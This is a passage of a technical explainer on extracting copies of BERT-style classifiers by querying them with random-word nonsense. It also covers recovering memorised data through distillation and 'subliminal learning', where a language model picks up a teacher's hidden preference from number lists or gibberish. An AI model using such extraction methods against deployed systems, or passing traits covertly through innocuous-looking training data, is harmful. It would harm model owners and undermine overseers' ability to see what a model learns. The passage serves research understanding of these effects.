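The bound is this weak because it has to hold for every possible student, including one that agrees with the victim on every string except real reviews, where it gives the opposite label. Real reviews are such a tiny fraction of all possible strings that random queries would almost never reveal the difference.

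This student is ruled out in practice because a network computes its answers to all strings from a limited set of features, rather than storing a separate answer for each string. For the word-weight victim, the features are word counts, and comparing real and random text by their word counts gives a much better bound than comparing them string by string.

Let $x$ now be the vector of word counts, with an extra entry of 1 for the bias, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of errors in the student's weights. The student's logit for $x$ is off by $\Delta \cdot x$. Write $\Sigma_V$ and $\Sigma_S$ for the average of $xx^\top$ over real inputs and over queries. Then

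$$\mathbb{E}_{D_V}\big[(\Delta \cdot x)^2\big] \;\le\; \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{D_S}\big[(\Delta \cdot x)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \max_{v} \frac{v^\top \Sigma_V\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_S\, v}$$

The number $\lambda$ plays the same role as $M$, but it depends on how strongly the queries vary each combination of features, not on how often they reproduce a whole sentence. A word that occurs in one review in 200 is only about twice as common in reviews as in the random queries. The worst single word is probably "the", which appears about once in a typical review sentence but only once in 400 random queries, a ratio of several hundred. Some combinations of common words would be even worse. Still, if $\lambda$ is 1,000 and the average squared error on queries is 0.0001, the average on real reviews is at most 0.1, which is small enough to leave most labels unchanged.

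In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2023) proved a result of this general type for some nonlinear models, without assuming a bounded density ratio. They require the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that the features vary by a reasonable amount in every direction across the training inputs. They describe their other assumptions as stylised. They also point out that even two-layer networks are not guaranteed to extrapolate beyond their training data without further assumptions about how the new data differ. No theorem therefore covers BERT, and the case for shared features rests largely on experiments.

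In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged the logits of ordinary language models in tables, with a row for each prompt and columns for the possible continuations. In each table, a modest number of basic rows was enough to approximate all the others as weighted sums. They then made the continuations meaningless by shuffling tokens among them. The linear relations between prompts stayed largely the same, so measurements made with nonsense also described the model's behaviour on real text.

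They also generated continuations of real Wikipedia text by combining the model's outputs on nonsense prompts. They first found the combination by testing the real prompt with nonsense continuations, so the method needed some of the model's outputs on that prompt. The results were worse than with meaningful prompts, but closer to the original model than an earlier checkpoint was. An untrained network didn't show the same low-rank structure, which appeared early in pretraining.

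In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn any model with approximately this structure by querying its logits. The proof assumes that the approximation improves quickly with more basic rows. In the model they measured, the error fell only as the number of rows to the power −0.1, so halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rows. The theorem therefore describes models whose approximation error falls much faster than that of real ones.

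### What one training step does

A student network doesn't solve equations. It learns through many small steps of gradient descent, and each step on a nonsense query also changes its answers to real text. For two classes, let $g(x)$ be the student's logit for input $x$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the victim's and the student's probabilities of "positive". A step on the nonsense query $u$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's parameters $\theta$ by

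$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(p(u) - q(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, g(u)$$

To a first approximation, the student's logit for a real text $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta g(x) \approx \eta\,\big(p(u) - q(u)\big)\,K(x,u), \qquad K(x,u) = \nabla_\theta\, g(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(u)$$

$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of two gradients. The gradient of $g(x)$ lists how sensitive the student's answer to $x$ is to each parameter. If the answers to $x$ and $u$ depend on entirely different parameters, $K$ is zero and training on $u$ doesn't change the answer to $x$. If $K$ is positive, training on $u$ moves both logits in the same direction.

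With more classes, $K$ becomes a matrix. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies an equation from Ren and Sutherland to language models and gives the matrix version, along with a factor for the softmax.

In the word-weight model, the gradient is the vector of word counts with a 1 for the bias, so $K$ is the number of matching word pairs between two texts, plus one. For the query "dull table" and the text "dull dull superb", the single "dull" in the first matches two in the second, so $K = 2 + 1 = 3$. If the student starts with all its weights at zero, its $q$ for the query is 0.5, while the victim's $p$ is 0.198. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's logit for "dull dull superb" changes by $0.1 \times (0.198 - 0.5) \times 3 = -0.09$, a small step towards the victim's logit of −1.1.

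A step on "superb table" has the opposite effect. The victim's $p$ is 0.891 and $K$ is 2, so the logit for "dull dull superb" rises by 0.08, away from the right answer. A large kernel means only that training on one text strongly affects another, and that effect can be harmful. The student eventually gets "dull dull superb" right because steps on other queries offset the harmful ones until the student matches the victim on all the queries.

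In BERT, every layer contributes to the kernel. The output layer contributes $r(x) \cdot r(u) + 1$, where $r$ is the representation that reaches it. A random string can therefore affect the answer to a review that shares no words with it, provided their representations overlap. One can measure the similarity of these representations inside the network.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) suggest that random inputs might work well because they probably activate a wider range of features than text from a narrow domain. Narrow text may activate only a few features, and these may overlap little with the ones a different task needs. Activating a wider range makes the kernel less likely to be close to zero. Their analysis assumes that student and teacher start from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a similar kind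 of transfer between language models doesn't require this.

The equation describes one small step and becomes less reliable over a full training run. The kernel changes as the network learns, and *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that it stays almost constant only in very wide networks with very small learning rates. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier proof that a student's first step on unrelated data moves it towards its teacher. The proof doesn't guarantee that later steps will also move the student towards the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point.

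### Copying an output layer exactly

The word-weight attack also works on BERT if the victim's developer has trained only the output layer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this case, in which the encoder (the network that turns a text into a representation) is frozen, meaning its parameters stay as they were after pretraining. Anyone can download BERT, so an attacker can compute exactly the same representation $r$ as the victim for any query. The only secrets are the rows $a_i$ of the output layer's matrix and the layer's constants $b_i$.

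The interface returns probabilities, and the difference between two log-probabilities is

$$\log p_i - \log p_1 = (a_i - a_1) \cdot r + (b_i - b_1)$$

These are the earlier equations with the entries of $r$ in place of word counts. The representation has 768 entries in BERT-base, so each difference between classes has 769 unknowns, and 769 queries are enough if their equations are independent. The attacker needs to know the representations but doesn't have to choose them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that vectors drawn uniformly at random are linearly independent with probability 1, and they use extra queries in practice to reduce the effect of rounding errors. The solution gives only the differences between rows, but those determine all the probabilities.

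On SST-2, 769 queries were enough to extract a copy that agreed with the victim on 100% of inputs. On MNLI, extraction needed about twice as many queries as the representation has dimensions, or 1,536 for BERT-base. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues report that extraction works with random strings as well as with real text from the task. This matches the algebra, since any set of queries that gives independent equations leads to the same output layer.

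These victims were easy to copy perfectly, but they were poor classifiers and would have little commercial value. With a frozen encoder, BERT-base got only 75% on SST-2 and 43% on MNLI, compared with 91% and 83% after fine-tuning the whole network.

When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fine-tuned the victims and repeated the attack, it failed. The attacker still used the public encoder, which no longer matched the victim's. The table shows the copies' agreement with a fine-tuned BERT-base victim after 1,536 queries.

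| Task | Queries | Agreement on real inputs | Agreement on random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Real sentences | 81% | 89% |
| SST-2 | Random strings | 63% | 90% |
| MNLI | Real pairs | 41% | 21% |
| MNLI | Random strings | 36% | 74% |

After training on random strings, the copy predicts the victim's answers to new random strings quite well, but it predicts the victim's answers to real text little better than chance. Its output layer had learned to reproduce the victim's answers from the wrong features, which worked only on the kind of input used in training. If the victim gave most random strings the same label, 90% agreement on them would also be fairly easy to reach.

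Krishna and colleagues' students avoided much of this problem because training also adjusted their encoders. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the methods by training a student in the usual way and then solving for a new output layer on top of its encoder. When the number of queries was a tenth of the training set's size, this usually improved the copies, by up to 3 points in accuracy and 4 in agreement. With fewer queries, it generally made them worse, probably because the student's encoder was still too different from the victim's.

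### Recovering random data that a teacher memorised

In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová trained teacher models on data with no pattern to learn. Their simplest teacher is a logistic regression with 1,600 weights. Each input is a list of 1,600 random numbers, and its label is one of two classes, chosen at random with equal probability. The teacher can therefore only memorise the labels. In theory, it can do this perfectly for up to about 3,200 examples, twice the number of weights.

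Behrens and Zdeborová trained a student on 80% of these examples, using the teacher's logits, and tested it on the remaining 20%. A student trained on the original labels could do no better than a coin flip on the held-out examples. But once the total number of examples reached about 1.26 times the number of weights, the student trained on logits got at least 99% of the held-out examples right.

Each logit gives the student one equation in the teacher's weights, so the threshold comes from counting equations. If the student trains on a fraction $\rho$ of $n$ examples and the teacher has $d$ weights, the student can solve for all $d$ weights when $\rho n \ge d$, or $n/d \ge 1/\rho$. For $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is 1.25, very close to the measured value. With 2,000 examples, the student trains on 1,600 logits and can find all 1,600 weights. It then matches the teacher on every possible input,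 including the 400 examples not in its training set. Below the threshold, the student can still beat chance because an incomplete set of equations limits what the weights could be.

Temperature matters when the student trains on probabilities instead of solving from logits. A very low temperature turns the soft labels into hard labels, which removes the teacher's finer distinctions, and a very high one also removes them by giving all the classes nearly the same probability. Within the useful range, a higher temperature makes the student copy the teacher's whole function, while a lower one makes it learn mainly the labels.

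Behrens and Zdeborová showed how much this can matter by training small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They stopped training some teachers after the teachers had memorised their 3,830 training sums but before they could do new ones. At a temperature of 10, which made the labels soft, students given enough examples were right on memorised sums they had not been shown and failed on new sums, just as the teacher did. At 0.1, which made the labels close to hard, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had, and some students learned the general rule that their teacher had not learned.

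An attacker who receives full probabilities can also choose the temperature. They can take logarithms to recover the differences between logits, then divide by any number. Rounding limits how precisely they can do this. A probability reported as 99.99% could mean a logit gap anywhere between 8.8 and 9.9, so much of the detail is lost when the victim model is confident.

More complex networks behaved less predictably. Behrens and Zdeborová trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units on 100,000 random examples in 100 classes. As the students received a larger share of the examples, they at first fit their own training examples less well. Past a certain share, their accuracy jumped to 100% on both training and held-out examples. This is probably because there are two different solutions, one that memorises the soft labels and one that reproduces the teacher. When a student would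 otherwise have recovered the teacher, removing even the smallest of the 100 probabilities from each soft label seriously hurt its performance.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 teacher had memorised 6,000 number sequences. Students that saw a fifth, half and four-fifths of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest right, respectively, far more than the 0.1% expected from guessing. None of the settings that Behrens and Zdeborová tried led to complete recovery.

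### Which assumptions fail for a fine-tuned victim

In both cases of near-complete recovery, the attacker has at least as many independent equations as unknowns. An attack on BERT-large has far fewer. The model has about 340 million parameters, and each SST-2 query returns one independent number, so 67,349 queries provide about one equation for every 5,000 parameters. Many different networks must therefore fit all of the victim's answers. If training tends to find one that also works on real reviews, much of the reason must be the weights it starts from.

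The features aren't fixed or known either, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that their solved copies agreed steadily less with the victim, falling from 100%, as they raised the learning rate for the victim's encoder. A student has to learn these changes from the same answers it uses to learn the output layer.

Even with enough answers, gradient descent might not find the right parameters. Solving the equations is routine for a linear victim. For deep networks, Stanton and colleagues identify optimisation difficulties as a key reason why students don't match their teachers even when they have the capacity to. They also found that matching the teacher more closely doesn't always make the student better on new data.

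The copy of a SQuAD model that Krishna and colleagues trained on random words seems to have learned the parts of the victim model's behaviour that real questions depend on most, such as matching words between question and passage, while getting many of the details wrong. It certainly didn't recover the whole victim, since it matched the victim much less closely on new nonsense than on real questions.

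## How much depends on what student and victim share beforehand?

To see how much the student's starting weights matter, Krishna and colleagues repeated the SQuAD attack with QANet, a question-answering network whose 1.3 million parameters start at random values instead of being pretrained like BERT's. They trained it with and without GloVe vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. They also tried XLNet-large, another pretrained language model that beats BERT-large on many tasks.

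The table shows each student's F1 on real SQuAD questions. The victim was a BERT-large model throughout.

| Training questions | QANet, no word vectors | QANet with word vectors | BERT-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.3 | 79.5 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Wikipedia queries | 54.0 | 58.9 | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| Random-word queries | 43.2 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

In the first row, QANet trained on the victim's answers, while the other two models trained on SQuAD's answers. This hardly affects the comparison, because training QANet on SQuAD's answers instead changed its score by at most 0.3 points.

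Replacing real questions with random words lowered the score of QANet without word vectors by 27 points, and those of BERT-large and XLNet-large by about 12 each. QANet could learn well enough from BERT-large's answers to real questions, but it did badly when gibberish was its only source of information about both English and the task.

QANet is also about 260 times smaller than BERT-large and has a different design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The effect of the word vectors is easier to interpret because nothing else changes. They added 9.2 points with real questions, 4.9 with Wikipedia queries and 12.7 with random-word queries. Word vectors let a network treat "film" and "movie" alike from the start. A network can't learn to do that from random strings, where "film" appears near "actor" no more often than chance, so it makes sense that the vectors helped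 most there.

### Better pretraining or a matching architecture?

An attacker may not know which pretrained model the victim's developer started from, but XLNet-large's results suggest that this matters little. When the victim was BERT-large, an XLNet-large student beat a BERT-large student by 1.8 points on random-word queries and 3.1 on Wikipedia queries. Its lead was 2.2 points when both students trained on real data, so the mismatch with the victim does not seem to have hurt its performance.

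Krishna and colleagues also mixed the two sizes of BERT, using Wikipedia queries.

| Victim | Student | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% | 81.2 |

The larger student did better with either victim, by an average of about 3 points on both tasks. Matching the student's size to the victim's also helped, by an average of 2.4 points on MNLI and 1.9 on SQuAD, and the BERT-base student did worse with the larger victim than with the smaller one. Krishna and colleagues call matching architectures "a secondary concern". That is fair for an attacker who wants accuracy, but within the BERT family the benefits of a larger student and a matching one are fairly close.

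The two models in a matched pair also start from the same downloaded weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing weights from that of sharing an architecture. It reports only accuracy, so a mismatched student could be nearly as accurate while reproducing fewer of its victim's peculiarities.

### Copying a classifier into other languages

A student's pretraining can also give the copy abilities that the victim lacks. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020) copied an English MNLI classifier into a student pretrained on more than 100 languages (XLM-R, a multilingual counterpart of RoBERTa). The victim was a RoBERTa-large model with 90.6% accuracy that returned only hard labels. They queried it with about 392,000 random-word pairs in English, made much as Krishna and colleagues made theirs.

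On real English pairs, the XLM-R-large copy was 78.6% accurate. A copy built on the English-only RoBERTa-large reached 84.3%, while copies built on the base versions of XLM-R and RoBERTa reached 69.0% and 74.8%. The victim and the query method were the same each time, so the 15-point gap between the best and worst copies comes from the choice of student.

Keskar and colleagues then tested the XLM-R-large copy on XNLI, a benchmark of English sentence pairs with human translations into 14 other languages. The table compares the copy with the same network trained on all of MNLI's real English pairs.

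| Test language | Trained on real English pairs | Trained on English gibberish | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1% | 77.0% | 12.1 |
| French | 84.1% | 71.5% | 12.6 |
| Arabic | 79.8% | 67.5% | 12.3 |
| Chinese | 80.2% | 67.6% | 12.6 |
| Swahili | 73.9% | 60.9% | 13.0 |
| Urdu | 73.8% | 60.3% | 13.5 |

The loss is between 12.1 and 14.5 points in all 15 languages. Training on gibberish therefore made the copy worse at the task in general but hardly weakened its transfer from English to other languages. Neither the queries nor the victim's labels contained any Urdu, so that transfer must depend on XLM-R's pretraining. In 14 of the 15 languages, the copy beat an older recurrent network trained on all the real English pairs.

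Keskar and colleagues fine-tuned the copy on 5% of MNLI's real pairs after the extraction, which raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 86.2% in English and from 60.3% to 68.3% in Urdu. But they don't report how accurate XLM-R-large is when fine-tuned on those pairs alone, so we can't tell how much the extraction contributed to the final result.

Pretraining doesn't make every kind of gibberish useful. When Keskar and colleagues drew their random words from papers about COVID-19 instead of Wikipedia, the student's accuracy fell from 78.6% to chance. Common words in those papers included "RNA", "respiratory" and "influenza". They conclude that queries have to resemble the victim's domain reasonably well. The victim might also have given nearly all the COVID-19 strings the same label, which would have left the student little to learn, but Keskar and colleagues don't report the distribution of its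 labels.

### What the attacker had before the first query

A Wikipedia vocabulary is a small piece of prior knowledge, and the COVID-19 result shows how much can depend on it. Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that papers on extraction often attribute success to a clever way of choosing queries when it really comes from what the attacker already has, especially data like the victim's.

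One experiment tested this by giving an attacker only a random share of the victim's real training inputs to use as queries. One copy was trained on the victim's soft labels, another on its hard labels and a third on the dataset's original labels. The copies were almost equally accurate and, where training speed was compared, improved at similar rates. An attacker with enough real inputs therefore gets little from the victim except labels, which human annotators could provide.

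This result doesn't carry over directly to random-word queries. Human annotators can't replace the victim there, because a random string has no correct label. The attacker's prior knowledge is instead in the pretrained student, the choice of common English words, and the pairing rules.

Shafran and colleagues also built a victim that gave its real answer when it was confident and a plausible but unrelated answer otherwise. Attackers who relied on unusual queries generally did much worse against this victim, so they had depended on getting informative answers to those queries. The effect was weaker for word-by-word nonsense and Wikipedia sentences on MNLI. The original victim was often highly confident about both, so many of these queries still received real answers.

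A fair control would measure how well the same attacker could do without the victim, using the same pretrained student and knowledge of the task, and spending the same money on the best available alternative. On SST-2, about 6,700 real sentences with human labels were enough to match the main random-word copy. Shafran and colleagues cite an Amazon price of four cents per label for images. At that price, 6,700 labels would cost about $270, compared with an estimated $62 for the extraction, and the attacker would still have to find the sentences. By this rough calculation, using the victim's answers saves the attacker a few hundred dollars, but not the cost of developing a language model, since the student's pretraining is free either way.

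Measuring the effect of the queries themselves requires a different control, one that varies only how the attacker makes the queries and keeps the student and the number of queries fixed. Krishna and colleagues' comparison of pairing rules comes close to this. Another useful check would be to shuffle the victim's answers among the queries before training. The student would have the same pretraining and see the same words, so if it still did better than chance, the improvement over chance couldn't come from how the victim responded to particular inputs.

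### Learning a task from unrelated outputs

In all these attacks, the student trains on the victim's outputs for the task itself, even if the inputs are strange. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the student acquires an ability or preference from teacher outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Li and colleagues study a simple case using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network has one hidden layer of 100 units, which feeds 10 outputs for the digits and 20 "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on real digits using only the 10 digit outputs, and reaches 96.4% accuracy. Its ghost outputs also change, because they depend on the same hidden layer.

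The student then learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. During training, it never sees a real digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. Li and colleagues then measure how well the student's digit outputs classify real digits, compared with the 10% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
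| Same starting weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, training only the ghost output layer | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

A student learned most of the task when it had the teacher's starting weights, but nothing measurable when it had different ones. The student needed to change its hidden layer, the only part that affects both kinds of output. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies the same effect in a network with two hidden layers and only three ghost outputs.

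### Why the starting weights matter

The kernel described earlier measures how a training step on one input changes the same kind of output for another input. Here the student is trained on one kind of output and tested on another, so Li and colleagues derive a version of the kernel that connects the two.

As a simple example, suppose a network has a single shared weight $w$, a digit output of $2wx$ and a ghost output of $-wx$. The teacher trains on the input $x = 1$, where its digit output is 0.5 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step raises $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The teacher's ghost output for a noise input of 3 then falls by 0.3.

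The student still has the original $w$ and takes a step to match this fall. Because its ghost output also falls when $w$ rises, the step raises $w$ by $0.1 \times (-3) \times (-0.3) = 0.09$. This raises its digit output at $x = 1$ by 0.18, in the direction the teacher learned. The minus sign in the ghost output cancels because it enters the calculation twice, once through the teacher and once through the student. If the student's ghost output were $+wx$ instead, matching the same fall would lower $w$ and move the student's digit output 0.18 in the wrong direction.

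The general derivation follows the same steps. Let $r(x)$ be the hidden layer's representation of an input, so that the digit logits are $A\,r(x)$ and the ghost outputs are $B\,r(x)$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $r(x)$ with respect to the shared parameters, and let $e$ be the correct label, written as a vector, minus the predicted probabilities. One step of teacher training on the digit $x$ changes the shared parameters by

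$$\Delta\theta_T = \eta_T\, J(x)^\top A^\top e$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate. For a noise image $u$, the teacher's ghost outputs change by approximately

$$\Delta h(u) \approx B\,J(u)\,\Delta\theta_T$$

The student starts from the same weights, so this change is exactly the gap between its ghost outputs and the teacher's. A step to reduce half the squared gap changes the student's shared parameters by

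$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J(u)^\top B^\top \Delta h(u)$$

and its digit logits for $x$ by about $A\,J(x)\,\Delta\theta_S$. Substituting the earlier equations into this one gives

$$\Delta z(x) \approx \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top e, \qquad M = A\,J(x)\,J(u)^\top B^\top$$

The vector $e$ points towards the correct label. The student's movement in that direction is proportional to $e^\top M M^\top e = \lVert M^\top e \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. So, to a first approximation, matching the ghost outputs on noise can't raise the student's loss on the digit.

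If the starting weights differ, the student's weights determine one of the two factors and the teacher's weights determine the other. Their product is no longer a matrix times its own transpose, so it can push the logits in either direction. A more basic problem is that the ghost loss doesn't depend on the student's digit output layer, so that layer stays at its random starting values. Even if the student's hidden layer learned to separate digits very well, the training would provide no information about which output stands for which digit.

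The number of ghost outputs also matters because $M$ has one column for each, so a single ghost output can transmit only one direction of change at a time. In the experiments, accuracy rose sharply between 1 and 10 ghost outputs, then levelled off, with the best students at about 83%. As with the earlier kernel, little transfers if $J(x)J(u)^\top$ is close to zero. Li and colleagues expect noise to avoid this because it activates many features, and noise did work better than real MNIST images in their experiments.

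The guarantee covers only one teacher step and one student step from the same starting point. With more steps, $J$ changes, and the teacher's training on other digits also affects its ghost outputs. Li and colleagues assume without proof that both effects are noise that averages out, but their measurements support this. Over 1,500 training steps, the student's logits moved weakly but persistently in the right direction, while those of a student with different starting weights barely moved that way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* also reports that the alignment was weak at each step but added up.

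### Transferring a preference through gibberish

Li and colleagues then tried a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They created a teacher by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) saying that the model loved cats. The teacher continued lists of numbers, and the researchers kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on up to 10,000 of these answers, without the system prompt.

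This student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of 2,000 responses. The original model did so in 3.1%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt did so in 2.9%. The preference therefore came from something in the numbers that the teacher with the cat prompt generated.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed the prompts that they gave to the teacher:

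| Teacher's prompts | Student responses naming the cat |
|---|---|
| Lists of random numbers | 90.8% |
| Gibberish: 5 to 12 random words | 63.1% |
| Medical questions | 34.3% |
| No fine-tuning | 3.2% |

They again credit the wider range of features that random inputs activate. But the three conditions differ in other ways. The teacher replied to gibberish and medical questions in ordinary language, and the filter removed only replies that mentioned "cat" or "cats". The teacher's system prompt also told it to fill its answers with love for cats, so words such as "kitten" or "purr" could have remained. The medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, which makes the training data more repetitive. The ranking of the three conditions is therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although leftover cat words don't affect the number result.

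The preference also seems to be spread widely through the model's activations. In a separate test, students learned to match only a few of the 3,584 dimensions in the teacher's final hidden states. Students that matched two to five randomly chosen dimensions still named the cat in 50–63% of responses.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how training on numbers can transfer a preference for cats. The link may be meaningful. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link is mostly accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. Noise disrupts meaningful associations, so it should weaken a signal that depends on them, but the transferred preference grew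 to 1.9 times its usual size in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times in Llama 3.1 8B.

On this account, a prompt about cats shifts the model's numbers through meaningless connections in its weights. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so training on the shifted numbers pushes it towards cats. A model with different weights would connect the numbers with something else. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show such connections are the only cause.

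In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along that vector's direction to their original values, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. A vector from one model also helped predict that model's number sequences more reliably than another model's, which would explain why preferences transfer poorly between models.

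Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In their experiments, the teacher's preference for an animal transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights. They suggest that a correction of limited rank can reproduce the teacher's numbers only by changing other behaviour too.

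They also found that transfer depended heavily on context. One Qwen student trained with the model's default system prompt preferred wolves in 50.4% of responses with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

Each of these explanations could be partly right. Accidental connections might determine which numbers the steering vector affects, and LoRA might make the student more likely to learn a simple vector. But two results count against the strongest versions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when all its weights were trainable, so LoRA can't be necessary in every model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred an ability that a single steering vector only partly reproduced.

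In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In their best setup, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A steering vector optimised directly for counting reached only 48.8%.

### Why XLNet didn't need BERT's weights

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to transfer letter counting to a model from another family, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. After training on the Qwen teacher's unrelated answers, Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% before training and 9.3% for a control student. Direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so the task wasn't too hard for it.

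XLNet-large also came from a different family than BERT-large, the victim it copied, but it trained on BERT-large's answers to SQuAD-style questions. An answer such as "the third and fourth words of the passage" means the same thing whichever network produces it, so the training loss measures how much the two models differ on the task itself. XLNet-large can reduce that loss using its own weights and features.

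Unrelated outputs provide no such common format. A ghost output of 0.7 carries information about digits only through the particular weights that connect the two, and the same is true of a few extra sevens in a list of numbers and cats. The student needs much the same connections for a change in one to produce the right change in the other. Shared starting weights are therefore essential when the digit network learns from ghost outputs, but not when a student learns from answers to the task.

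A language model can pick up a teacher's preference without starting from the same model, but the effect is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 97% of Pythia students that started from the same model as the teacher ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those students, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different initial weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, but their median gain was 0.8 points.

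Some of this weaker transfer may depend on simple statistics. The same paper replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 40–92% of the effect remained. Language models trained on similar text may share some associations with particular numbers even if their weights differ.

The student in Krishna and colleagues' main attack had both advantages, because it saw task answers and started from the same pretrained BERT as the victim. Shared starting weights could explain some of the 2-point advantage of matched BERT pairs, and might help the student reproduce the victim's peculiarities. Using one MultiBERTs model to attack another would separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared architecture, because these models have the same architecture but different pretraining seeds.

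## Do nonsense and real inputs look alike inside the network?

If random strings can teach a student about film reviews because both depend on the same features, the network's representations should show some sign of this. We can feed reviews and random strings to a single network and check whether it represents them alike. We can also feed the same texts to two networks, such as a victim and its copy, and check whether both represent those texts alike. These comparisons are easy to confuse, but they can give different results. For example, a copy could represent every text just as its victim does while both networks represent reviews and random strings very differently.

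### Detecting nonsense from the victim's activations

The most direct evidence about a single network comes from a defence that Krishna and colleagues tried, in which the victim's owner detects nonsense queries and returns random answers to them. They trained a classifier to tell real inputs from Wikipedia queries using only the victim's last-layer representation of each input, its logits, or both. They then tested the classifier on new Wikipedia queries, random-word queries, and real inputs with their words shuffled. The table shows how accurately it distinguished each kind of fake input from real ones, where guessing would give 50%.

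| Task | What the classifier reads | Wikipedia queries | Random-word queries | Shuffled real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Last layer | 99.2% | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| | Logits | 90.7% | 91.2% | 82.3% |
| | Both | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | Last layer | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| | Logits | 81.5% | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| | Both | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The victim represents nonsense differently from real text. The classifier identified random-word queries almost perfectly from the victim's last layer, even though the classifier's training data contained none.

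These accuracies also limit how much the two sets can overlap. Let $P(h)$ and $Q(h)$ be the probabilities that a real input and a nonsense input have the representation $h$. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible classifier picks whichever probability is larger, so its error rate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_h \min\big(P(h), Q(h)\big)$$

The sum is the share of probability that the two sets have in common. This overlap is twice the lowest possible error rate, so it is at most twice the error rate of any actual classifier. For random-word queries on MNLI, the overlap is at most 1.8% in the last layer and 17.6% in the logits. On SQuAD, the limits are 2.2% and 30.6%.

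The classifier may be detecting something other than meaninglessness. Wikipedia-based queries differ from real MNLI pairs in topic and in how the second text relates to the first. When real MNLI sentences are shuffled, which preserves their topic and vocabulary, accuracy from the last layer falls to 88.9%. Accuracy doesn't fall this way on SQuAD, perhaps because its real passages also come from Wikipedia. Topic would then have helped little in training, and the classifier probably learned to recognise jumbled questions, which shuffling also produces. Krishna and colleagues report no shuffling test for SST-2, the task on which random words gave the best copy.

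A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how well someone trained it. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets without training anything. It needs a function $k(a,b)$ that measures the similarity of two vectors, such as $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If $r$ and $r'$ are representations of two random real texts, and $u$ and $u'$ those of two random nonsense texts, then

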